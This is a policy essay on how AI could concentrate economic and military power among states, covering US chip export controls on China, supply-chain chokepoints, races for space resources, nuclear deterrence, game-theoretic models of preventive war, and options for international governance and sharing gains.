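The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 report, finds that American restrictions keep China's total AI computing power substantially below America's. Chinese companies have partly worked around the restrictions by smuggling chips, distilling American models and renting computing power in other countries.

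An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the renting of advanced computing power by companies based in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that covered chips now need an American licence if they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides such a company with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later begins to serve a company based in China. Sales of certain chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because the American government thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on.

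The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. After years of restrictions, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American models on sale. It might have been level or ahead without the restrictions, but there is no way to check. Scarcity also encouraged Chinese developers to design models that need less computing, which made those models cheaper and more attractive abroad.

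The November rule may have more effect. Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power overseas, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses that access entirely, according to a person familiar with its operations. Its next flagship could slip to the middle of 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that limits on distillation mostly affect the refinement of existing models, while limits on computing power affect the large initial training runs behind new ones. These forecasts date from the rule's first weeks, and some come from anonymous sources. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

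Much depends on whether Chinese chips can fill the gap. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. By that measure, which overstates the difference for some kinds of work, China would need 25 of Huawei's chips to replace one of Nvidia's. It has the electricity to run them, but its factories struggle to make enough. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is a critical year for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

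China's shortage of chips probably affects its share of world output more than its lag in models does. A company can catch up with a better model in a few months by copying it, but it cannot copy the chips it would need to run ten million AI workers instead of one million.

Export controls reduce American companies' sales and can make foreign customers less willing to rely on them. When Washington restricted a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, the company reported a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Those sales would have helped fund Nvidia's research, but they now support Chinese chipmakers. Controls on AI models can also drive away customers in friendly countries. Rhodium Group describes how Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model for every user days after launch, when the discovery of a way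 around its safeguards brought export controls into play. The incident strengthened fears that Washington could cut off access to American AI at short notice, which gives users a good reason to prefer Chinese models that they can download and keep using.

### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of production that buyers cannot do without and that very few suppliers can perform. A supplier at a chokepoint has power because withholding its product can halt production worth many times the sales it loses. Suppose a robot worth $100,000 contains $500 worth of special magnets. If the magnet maker withholds them, it gives up $500 of sales and halts $100,000 of production.

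American controls on Chinese chipmaking depend on suppliers that are mostly foreign. They include the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, and TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The Netherlands produces only about 1 percent of world output, but the United States needs its cooperation. WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports that American senators have proposed bills to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

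ASML's position gives the Dutch government less freedom than it seems to, because the company depends on foreign suppliers. Its best machines use light sources developed in San Diego and mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, so the US or German government could also stop production. A chokepoint gives a small state strong bargaining power with other members of the same supply chain, but it is unlikely to let the state act alone.

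China's chokepoints are at the other end of the supply chain. Rhodium Group argues that China's control of critical minerals, magnets and batteries would let it restrict American production of robots and self-driving vehicles. It also judges that China is the only country with a credible path to making nearly everything in the AI supply chain by itself, from minerals to finished devices. The United States and its allies can match that range only together. A country that fell behind in AI but kept control of magnets could therefore demand a share of the gains, or at least access to the technology, in exchange for supplying them.

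Fast growth would make an interruption in magnet supplies more damaging. If a country's stock of machines would otherwise double in a year, six months without magnets would leave it with 29 percent fewer machines than it would have had, and it would stay 29 percent behind for as long as growth continued at the same rate. But the threat of cutting off supplies weakens each time a government uses it, because buyers start looking for substitutes. Advanced AI might find them much faster than human engineers would. The mineral deposits are widespread, so most of the delay in developing new supplies comes from building mines and refineries, which better designs can speed up only to a point.

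### Taking resources that nobody owns

The spread of technology would eventually close most gaps between countries on Earth, because limits on land and technology would slow the leader first. If every country then had the same technology and ran on the sunlight falling on its own land, the United States would have about 6 percent of world output and Russia, the largest country, about 11 percent.

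Davidson argues that a leading country could make its lead last by using a temporary advantage to take resources that nobody yet owns, above all in space. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so collectors in space could in principle raise the energy available by 31 doublings. The balance of power depends less on the amount of extra energy than on who collects it. A country with 90 percent of world output that took 90 percent of the solar system's resources would keep its share even after other countries had copied all its technology.

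The race would concentrate power further only if the leader took a larger share of the resources than its share of output. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of output could get more than 90 percent of the resources. One reason it might is that factories in space could copy themselves from material already there, so arriving early matters more than arriving with a larger fleet. Suppose two countries send factories in the ratio of 60 to 40 and the factories double every year. If both arrive together, the ratio stays the same. A six-month head start would give the larger country 68 percent of the factories, and a five-year head start would give it 98 percent. If the factories doubled every month, a six-month head start would be enough for 99 percent.

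SpaceX could soon give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, once its largest rocket, Starship, is flying. In a November 2026 podcast in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord*, Davidson and the former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack discussed the reasons for this lead and whether America could use it to shut rivals out of space. One possible means is Golden Dome, a planned missile defence with interceptors in orbit, since a weapon that can hit a climbing missile could probably also hit a rocket carrying satellites. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking American spacecraft, blinding them with lasers from the ground or striking launch sites.

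On the podcast, Davidson and Parrack also discussed whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, since China builds factories faster but America launches more. They listed several advantages of moving first, including scarce orbital positions, more chances to learn from failure, and material found in space, which doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Using that material could make a head start very hard to overcome. Suppose a factory in space used it to double in size every year for ten years. To catch up, a country starting at the end of that decade would have to launch about a thousand times as much as the first country did at the start.

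The 99 percent forecast gives limited support for permanent dominance. It depends on Starship working as planned and on China being slow to build its own large reusable rockets. It also covers only launch capacity, and nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself in orbit. If such a factory takes decades longer to develop than others take to copy the rocket, the launch lead will be gone before it secures much more than the best orbits.

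Space law gives other states grounds to object but little means of stopping a determined leader. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined, lets every country use space and forbids national appropriation of it. Governments disagree about whether this bars companies from keeping what they mine. A 2015 American law gives citizens ownership of resources they extract from asteroids. Under the Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, extraction is not in itself appropriation. China and Russia have not signed the Accords. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have put such resources under an international regime, but no major space power joined it.

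The Outer Space Treaty's rules fit sunlight and orbits badly. A country could surround the Sun with collectors without claiming to own any part of space, and the treaty would require only that it show due regard for other countries and consult them before interfering with their activities. The treaty has no court or police of its own, and any member can leave it on a year's notice. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, coordinates orbital positions and radio frequencies, largely on a first-come, first-served basis. Operators lose some of their rights if they fail to launch enough of their satellites by set deadlines, which prevents them from hoarding rights they don't use but favours whoever can launch fastest.

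## When an economic lead becomes power over other states

Space law, like any agreement among states, binds a leading country only if other states can enforce it. Whether they can depends on how much power the country's economic lead gives it over them. The extreme case is Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination requires more advanced technology over time, since a technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination is also harder to achieve than the power to destroy, because a state that can ruin all the others does not dominate them if they can ruin it in return.

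Between 1945 and 1949, the United States had the world's only nuclear weapons and more than a quarter of world output. Even so, the Soviet Union installed communist governments across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The American government had few bombs at first and did not want another war. To gain power over other states, a government has to turn its country's output into something they fear, need or want, usually through weapons, dependence or payment.

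### Weapons, dependence and payment

A poorer country can match a richer one's military spending for a while by devoting a larger share of its output to arms. If its output is a tenth as large, it has to spend 30 percent of that output to match a rival that spends 3 percent. Arsenals also take decades to build up, so a new economic lead normally takes a long time to change the military balance.

Fast growth would shorten that delay. Suppose two countries each produce 100 a year and have spent 3 a year on arms for twenty years, so each has 60 worth of weapons. One of them then begins to double its output every year but still spends 3 percent on arms. It spends 6 in the first year, then 12, 24 and 48, which adds 90 in four years, more than it built in the previous twenty years.

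A state can gain power over others without a war if they depend on it, because it can threaten to withhold what they need. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips and China had 15 percent. A government whose hospitals, tax offices and factories ran on foreign AI could lose the use of all of them in one dispute. Countries such as India, Japan and South Korea hope to control some part of the supply chain, so that others also depend on them, but Segal doubts that most can.

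It is less clear whether governments or AI companies would hold this power. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off in a quarrel over taxes or content rules. American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while the federal government budgeted about $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in 2025. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons showed that Washington can't count on its own companies to cooperate.

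A rich state can also pay others to cooperate. If a country produced 60 percent of world output, it could give 1 percent of its output to a country that produced 1 percent of the world's and raise that country's income by 60 percent. Under the Marshall Plan, which began in 1948, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion, or roughly 5 percent of one year's American output. Most of the recipients joined NATO in 1949, though probably more out of fear of the Soviet Union than gratitude. Payments work best on governments that already partly agree with the payer. The United States spent more than $2 trillion on its war in Afghanistan, whose economy was less than a thousandth the size of the American economy, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

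### Weapons without workers or soldiers

Binder expects automation to tie military power much more closely to output. A country whose arms factories ran without people could make more shells, drones and other weapons than any rival, and would need ever fewer soldiers to use them. A state with a small population could therefore field more firepower than a far more populous state that had not automated. Binder adds that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base once industry no longer needs workers.

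Jacob Stokes is more doubtful. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he argues that building AGI would not automatically give either the United States or China geopolitical dominance. The state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence, and sometimes that might fail. AGI would also have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Stokes lists ways AGI could weaken the state that built it, such as losing control of the system or political upheaval at home.

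These two views apply to different stages, so they conflict less than they seem to. Stokes's argument fits the first years after AGI, when a country has excellent software but the same factories as before. Binder's applies after those factories have multiplied, which would take several years even in Binder's simulation.

Two essays from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, also concern the early stage. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would help armies mainly by making decisions better and faster, and that political and military realities limit the value of both. *The Path of Most Resistance* rejects the comparison with a nuclear "wonder weapon" because AGI would produce strategic surprise only after armed forces had built it into their capabilities. Neither point weakens the advantage a country would have from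 making fifty times as many missiles as its rival.

Cheap weapons may help weaker states in the meantime. The defence analyst Scharre (2026) argues that drones and AI let smaller states and armed groups fight more effectively than their size would suggest, and calls the war with Iran the first American experience of this. That seems right while drones are cheap, widely sold and expensive to shoot down. But drones are made in factories, so a state with an automated economy could eventually make far more drones and drone defences than any other state.

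### Qing China and Beckley's measure

Qing China was the world's largest economy when it lost the First Opium War (1839–42) to Britain. But the Qing government collected only a few percent of China's output in taxes, and its soldiers were spread across the empire with outdated weapons. Britain won with a small army and steamships that could sail up rivers. In 1842 its troops took Zhenjiang, where the canal that carried grain to Beijing crossed the Yangtze, and the Qing court accepted British terms.

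The political scientist Michael Beckley takes cases like this as evidence that total output is a poor measure of power. In the Belfer Center's *Stop Obsessing About China*, he reports that such totals predict who wins disputes and wars little better than a coin toss. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he proposes measuring net resources instead, meaning what a country has left after costs such as feeding and policing its people. A simple proxy is GDP multiplied by GDP per head, which ranks large but poor countries lower than GDP alone does.

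The table shows this measure, calculated from Maddison's estimates and from the 2025 shares of world output. Each figure is China's total divided by its rival's, so a number above 1 means China was ahead.

| | GDP | GDP × GDP per head |
|---|---|---|
| China and Britain, 1820 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| China and Britain, 1870 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| China and the United States, 2025, market rates | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| China and the United States, 2025, PPP | 1.34 | 0.44 |

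On this measure, Britain overtook China sometime between 1820 and 1870. The measure therefore explains the Second Opium War (1856–60) better than the First, when the two countries were probably still close. It also puts the United States well ahead of China today, even at PPP.

Full automation would make it less useful to correct GDP by multiplying it by GDP per head. This is the same as squaring GDP and dividing by population, so if two countries have equal output, the one with half as many people scores twice as high. That makes some sense when people consume most of what a country produces. If each person needs $3,000 a year, a billion people need $3 trillion, which is three quarters of a $4 trillion economy but less than 1 percent of a $400 trillion one. Once machines do the work, nearly all output is available for other uses, and total output becomes a better guide to what a government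 could spend on power.

### Nuclear weapons

North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make an American invasion very unlikely. A state that could outgrow all others would still lack a decisive strategic advantage if a poor rival could destroy its cities. But nuclear weapons don't stop the richer state from growing, so a deterrent can protect a country's independence while its share of world output shrinks to almost nothing.

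Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence has held because disarming a rival has cost too much. An attacker would have to try to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and silo before the rival could fire, then shoot down any missiles launched by those that survived. If a new missile cost $1 million and the interceptor that stops it cost $10 million, a poor state could offset $1 billion of its rival's missile defence by spending $100 million on missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the rival could counter those missiles for $10 million.

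Pimpale also expects satellites and underwater drones to make submarines much easier to find. More accurate missiles could destroy their targets with smaller warheads, and the lower death toll might make leaders less reluctant to strike. However, the interceptor in the cost example becomes a hundred times cheaper, while Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor's price level with the missile's. A leader with several times its rival's output could still win that contest by outspending the rival.

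A disarming strike would also have to be almost perfect. Against 500 warheads, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of stopping each one would still face five on average. For an even chance of stopping all 500, it would need to raise that to about 99.9 percent. No government could test such a system fully before relying on it. Deterrence is therefore likely to survive a large economic lead, although a trailing state might lose confidence in its weapons long before they stopped working.

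### Why a declining state might attack

A state that expects to fall behind may have a reason to fight while it is still strong, even if nobody has threatened it. James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is destructive, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't be held to the settlement later.

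Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 to its owner in each of two periods. A war costs each side 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. The declining state would win with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second. If it fights in the first period, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. In the second period, the rising state has to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, so it attacks.

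| | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Both keep to a 0.7 / 0.3 split | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Best offer it can trust, if its later chance is 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Best offer it can trust, if its later chance is 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both sides would be better off splitting the prize 0.7 to 0.3 in both periods than fighting. But the rising state could break that promise in the second period, when the declining state would be too weak to do anything about it. If the declining state's later chance of winning were 0.6, it could count on 0.5 in the second period, so peace could be worth up to 1.5 to it and a deal would hold. In this example, a deal is possible whenever the later chance is at least 0.4.

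The result depends somewhat on which state sets the later terms. If the declining state set them, it would leave the rising state 0.7, the amount that state could get by fighting, and keep 0.3. Peace would then be worth 1.3 to the declining state, the same as war. If its later chance of winning were 0.1 instead of 0.2, war would be better even on these favorable terms.

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears an invasion. This can happen even when the rival is not greedy and each side understands the other perfectly. German leaders risked a general war in 1914 partly because Russian power was growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon reads the 1991 Gulf War similarly. Iraq would not have invaded the United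 States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given it great leverage over a country that relied on oil.

### Why speed matters

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that war becomes likely when power shifts too far within a single period. Avoiding war saves what it would have destroyed, and the two sides can use that saving to compensate the side losing power. The saving can make up for a small loss of power in each period, but not a large loss all at once.

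For instance, suppose that the dispute continues indefinitely and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize. If the declining state fights now, with a 0.7 chance of winning, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56 a period. If its chance drops to 0.2 by the next period, the rising state could then get 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, by fighting. That would leave at most 0.36 for the declining state, so it attacks now. If its chance drops only to 0.6, the rising state could get 0.32 by fighting, so the declining state can keep up to 0.68 and prefers peace. The same is true at each step if its chance keeps falling by 0.1 a period, so it can reach 0.2 after five periods without a war. In this example, the largest fall in one period that doesn't cause a war is 0.25.

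A period here is the time the two sides need to agree on new terms, and automated growth could shift power substantially in that time. Suppose, crudely, that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two rivals' combined output. Two economies start equal, and one doubles every year while the other grows by 3 percent a year. The slower one's chance falls from 50 percent to 34 percent after one year and 21 percent after two. With the same limit of 25 percentage points, a deal would hold if they could revise it every year, but not if they could revise it only every two years. If the faster economy grew by 10 percent a year instead of doubling, the same 25-point fall would take about 17 years.

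Power can also jump when a technology crosses a threshold or, in Powell's example, when a state gains a mountain pass that makes it much harder to attack. In a scenario from a paper OpenAI published in February 2026, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By the time the last of America's planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, the science would be fifty years ahead of where it had been expected to be when that submarine retired. A country that relies on submarines for its deterrent could lose much of its security in a few years, even if its economy kept pace.

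The theory does not fully explain why some rising states go to war. It predicts that they will keep the peace because they expect their position to improve. But Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. In Japan's case, one reason may be that it depended on American oil. After Washington cut off the supply in 1941, Japan's leaders had little reason to expect their position to improve. The leaders of a fast-growing state that needed a rival's chips or magnets might reason the same way.

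Leaders also have to believe that a large shift in power is coming. The Perry World House essay on international security concludes that policymakers will have little reason to start a war over AGI if they accept that its military value is limited. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state gets it. The two essays differ mostly on how much power advanced AI would bring, so the risk may depend more on what a worried government expects AI to do soon than on what AI can do.

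### What trailing states might do

A trailing state can try to balance the leader by arming itself or by allying with other states. Matching the leader's arms without allies gets harder every year if the leader's economy keeps doubling, unless the trailing state can rely on nuclear weapons. An alliance works better if its members together produce more than the leader and keep trading with one another.

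A weaker state can also join the leader in exchange for technology and protection. This may be the best choice for small countries, but it has its own commitment problem. A leader that is twice as strong as its new ally today and twenty times as strong in five years can rewrite the terms, and the ally will know this when it signs. The ally would be better off asking for things that are hard to take back, such as factories on its own soil or copies of the models.

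Threats against the leader are more useful early. Pimpale lists disrupting the leader's supply chain, corrupting its AI training data and sabotaging training runs, and warns that these threats stop working once the leader has trained good enough AI systems. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study that simulated thousands of possible races between two economies, likewise found that intervention by the follower works much better while the gap is small. Intervention could delay or prevent a lead built on deployment and investment, but it did little against AI that was already speeding up its own improvement. A follower that believed this would have to act before it was sure it was losing. In the US, CNAS recommends that the government rehearse how and when it might block a Chinese AGI project, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China succeeds first.

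Striking first makes sense only if the expected losses from war are small enough. In the two-period example, with a later chance of 0.2, the declining state prefers peace once its losses from war exceed 0.4, even if peace leaves it with nothing in the second period. Losses in a nuclear war would be far larger, so a trailing state is unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed leader openly just to avoid worse terms. It might still attack if it expected to lose its independence altogether, so a leader that appears to want domination is in more danger than one that only grows. Sabotage and cyberattacks are more likely because they risk smaller losses and are easier to deny, though either could lead to a larger war.

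The leader can reduce the danger by giving up part of its advantage. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, so that nobody had a reason to attack them. A leader in AI could similarly share chips or models, or accept limits by treaty, but it would have to do so while it was still ahead. The United States currently does the opposite by restricting chip exports.

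## How concentrated output changes the case for international governance

A leading state could make its lead less threatening by accepting limits in a treaty, but this requires both demand for international governance and a supply of it. Demand is how much states want binding rules and what they would give up to get them. Supply depends on whether any state or group of states is able and willing to write, administer and enforce the rules. As output becomes concentrated, both change, sometimes in opposite directions.

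### When one large state pays for order

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the world economy needs one country to stabilise it. That country has to keep buying other countries' goods and lending abroad during a slump, and support banks in a panic. He blamed the depth of the Great Depression on the lack of such a country, since Britain could no longer fill that role in 1929 and the United States was unwilling to. Political scientists built hegemonic stability theory on this idea. It holds that cooperation among states depends on a dominant state, or hegemon, which wins other countries over by supplying ready money, open markets and foreign investment. According to *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, the theory also predicts that cooperation weakens as the dominant state declines.

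In this theory, international order is a public good, which benefits every state whether or not it has paid. Suppose a system for detecting engineered viruses costs $30 billion a year and is worth $100 billion a year to the world, and each state benefits in proportion to its output. A state with 40 percent of world output gains $40 billion, so it will pay the whole cost even if no other state contributes. A state with 26 percent, the American share at market exchange rates, gains $26 billion and would lose $4 billion by paying alone. The system might never be built, although it is worth more than three times its cost.

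If the system can vary in size, the leader's share matters more gradually. Suppose that spending *q* billion dollars on it brings the world benefits of 20√*q* billion dollars. The best amount for the world is $100 billion, because each dollar beyond that brings less than a dollar of benefit. If the leader has a share *s* of world output and decides alone, it will spend 100 × *s*² billion dollars. The other states will add nothing, because spending another dollar would then bring each of them less than a dollar of benefit.

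| Largest state's share | Its spending ($ billion) | Net benefit to the world ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 7 | 45 |
| 40% | 16 | 64 |
| 60% | 36 | 84 |
| 90% | 81 | 99 |

On these numbers, concentration improves governance only where each state's benefits are proportional to its output. In those areas, a state with nearly all of world output would run the system almost as well as a world government. The leading state gains nothing from a rule that protects small states from it, however large its share of output.

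Snidal's *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985) distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. In the benevolent version, the dominant state pays and the small ones benefit for free, as in the example. In the coercive version, it makes the others pay, much as a government collects taxes, and it may charge them more than the order is worth. Both versions assume that the other states cannot organise themselves, but Snidal argues that a few large states often can. In the virus example, the United States would gain $26 billion and China about $17 billion, which together is more than the system costs. If they paid $18 billion and $12 billion, they would come out $8 billion and $5 billion ahead. Each could credibly threaten to stop paying if the other did, because neither would gain by carrying on alone. A state with 40 percent of world output could not credibly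 make that threat, because it would gain even if it paid for the whole system. The decline of a dominant state can therefore encourage cooperation, since it then needs partners.

Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, asked why states want standing institutions when they could bargain over each problem as it arises. An institution makes each new agreement easier to negotiate, informs members about what others are doing, and discourages cheating, because a state that cheats on one agreement will find it harder to get the next. Keohane later argued that institutions can outlast the dominant state that founded them, since maintaining an institution is easier than creating one.

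Other critics disputed the idea that a dominant state would want to supply open trade. Joanne Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* traces the dispute to three assumptions: that a dominant state prefers free trade, that free trade is a public good, and that only a dominant state can supply it. The objections to the first two get stronger as output becomes more concentrated. A very large buyer can gain from a tariff because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep its business. It can also open its markets, or its AI systems, to friendly states and close them to everyone else.

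### Why a dominant state might bind itself

A state that emerges from a great war far stronger than the others can dominate them, withdraw, or build an order that they accept. After 1945 the United States mostly chose to build an order. *Crisis of the Old Order*, a chapter of the political scientist G. John Ikenberry's book *Liberal Leviathan*, describes a bargain in which the United States supplied security and open markets and the Western powers bound themselves together in pacts of mutual restraint. By accepting limits on its power, the United States eased its partners' fears that it would dominate or abandon them. It also set rules in its favour that might still hold after its lead had shrunk.

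Suppose a leading state and a group of weaker states divide benefits worth 100 in each of two periods. The leader could take 70 by force now but only 40 later, because the others are catching up, and using force costs it 20 each time. It would end up with 50 now and 20 later, a total of 70, and the weaker states would get 90. If everyone accepted a rule that split the benefits equally, each side would get 100 over the two periods.

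The result changes if the leader expects to grow. Suppose automation will let it take 95 in the second period at a cost of only 5.

| | Leader, using force | Weaker states, if the leader uses force | Each side, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader expects to decline | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Leader expects to grow | 140 | 35 | 100 |

A growing leader would reject the equal split. A deal is still possible because avoiding force saves 25, but the weaker states could get at most 60 of the 200. They would have to receive almost all of that in the first period, since the leader could later take 90 regardless of its promises. Ikenberry's argument therefore applies best to a leader at its peak, but a state in the middle of an industrial explosion would not think it had peaked.

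There is decent evidence that institutions last. Ikenberry's *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* responds to neorealists, who expected the Western alliances to lose influence once the Soviet threat ended. NATO instead took in new members. The evidence that institutions constrain the leading state is weaker. Two counterexamples come from the United States when it had about a quarter of world output. In 1971, without consulting its partners, it stopped exchanging dollars for gold, which ended the central promise of the postwar monetary system. Since December 2019, the World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases because the United States blocks the appointment of its judges.

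A leader with a much larger share could also do without some agreements. In the virus example, the leader had 40 percent of world output and gained $10 billion, after costs, by paying for worldwide detection. If its automated factories could instead protect its own population for $15 billion and give it $35 billion of the benefit, it would gain $20 billion after costs and have no reason to pay for the worldwide system. The other states would lose the $60 billion benefit they had been getting for free. Similarly, a leader that could make its own lithography machines and magnets would no longer have to bargain with the Netherlands and China for them.

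### What weaker and stronger states want from rules

As output becomes more concentrated, weaker states have more reason to want international rules that protect them and give them a share of the gains, but they have less to offer in return. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that most countries without their own frontier models will by default get the disruption from AI and little of the benefit. Europeans might be better off in absolute terms and still be unable to refuse American demands for land, resources or military bases.

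Leicht advises countries to acquire something to trade. They could build data centres for American AI companies in exchange for access to every model sold in the United States, and they could refuse to sell their robotics and chip-equipment firms to foreign buyers. He suggests making these deals with companies rather than with Washington, because a treaty could collapse over an unrelated dispute, whereas a company with billions invested abroad would lobby to keep its promises. The most ambitious option is a jointly owned frontier model, which he estimates would cost $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand could pay for it with less than 0.4 percent of their yearly output. Leicht doubts they will, because no treasury wants to borrow for a project that has no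 business case and that the United States would probably try to stop with tariffs, chip restrictions or cuts in intelligence sharing.

Leading states mostly want to avoid war and accidents. A state with 60 percent of world output has more to lose from a runaway AI system or an engineered plague than one with 20 percent, so concentration should make the leading state more interested in preventing them. That state can regulate its own laboratories without a treaty, but it and other countries need treaties to restrain each other.

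The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an example of a compromise between strong and weak states. Five states kept their nuclear weapons, and the others gave up the right to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country joined, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than American officials feared in the 1960s, but the five still have theirs. If economic power becomes concentrated in two or three states, an AI treaty of this kind seems more likely than one that binds all states equally.

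### Bretton Woods and the Baruch Plan

The best historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States had an unusually large lead. Historians put its share of world manufacturing at around half in 1945, and Paul Bairoch estimates that it was about 45 percent in 1953. Its share of total output was much smaller, although writers often give that as half too. Maddison puts it at 27 percent in 1950 at purchasing power parity, and it was probably nearer a third in 1945, before Europe and Japan had recovered. American leaders set up a new monetary order in these years but failed to get international control of atomic energy.

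Delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods in July 1944 and agreed to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Members would fix their currencies against the dollar, which the United States would exchange for gold, and a country short of foreign money could borrow from the Fund. The British negotiator, John Maynard Keynes, had proposed a more generous scheme under which the United States might have had to lend about $23 billion. The Americans limited their contribution to $2.75 billion. Votes roughly followed contributions, which gave the United States around 30 percent of them.

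Several things made the Bretton Woods agreement easy to reach. Countries rebuilding their industry needed American machinery and the dollars to buy it. Britain had little choice, and in 1946 it accepted an American loan of $3.75 billion on terms that many in London resented. Each side risked only a limited amount of money, and anyone could see whether a country had kept its exchange rate fixed. The system also did not need every country to join. The Soviet Union sent delegates to the conference but never became a member, which did the International Monetary Fund little harm.

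In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect everything else. It would punish violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

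Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto. On 30 December the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

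Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs and knew how to build more. This was a commitment problem, since no one could have forced the Americans to give up their bombs in the last stage. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs before knowing whether the Soviet programme had stopped. The Soviet Union also had an alternative to a deal, since it was only three years from having its own bomb. American economic power could not change this, because the Soviet Union was not asking for money.

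The different outcomes suggest that a large lead helps more with agreements that work without the rival than with agreements that are worthless without it. Even agreements that don't need the rival can fail. In 1948, more than 50 countries signed a charter for an International Trade Organization, which the United States had promoted from the start. Congress never approved the charter, and the Truman administration stopped seeking approval in 1950.

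### Sharing the gains through taxes and competition rules

Financial agreements resemble Bretton Woods more than the Baruch Plan, because states can divide money in any proportion and admit members to an agreement one at a time. Korinek and Stiglitz propose several such agreements to help developing countries share in the gains from AI. Since they think direct transfers between countries are unlikely, they concentrate on changing the rules that determine who earns what.

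Korinek and Stiglitz's main proposal is for taxes. A multinational company can shift profits to low-tax countries through the prices its subsidiaries charge one another, so they suggest adding up its worldwide profits and assigning a share to each country by formula. Suppose an AI company makes $100 billion in profit, and one country accounts for 2 percent of its sales but 10 percent of its users. At a 15 percent tax rate, that country would collect $300 million under a formula based on sales and $1.5 billion under one based on users. The choice of formula could matter as much to a poor country as the tax rate. Korinek and Stiglitz also support a global minimum tax so that countries do not compete by cutting rates.

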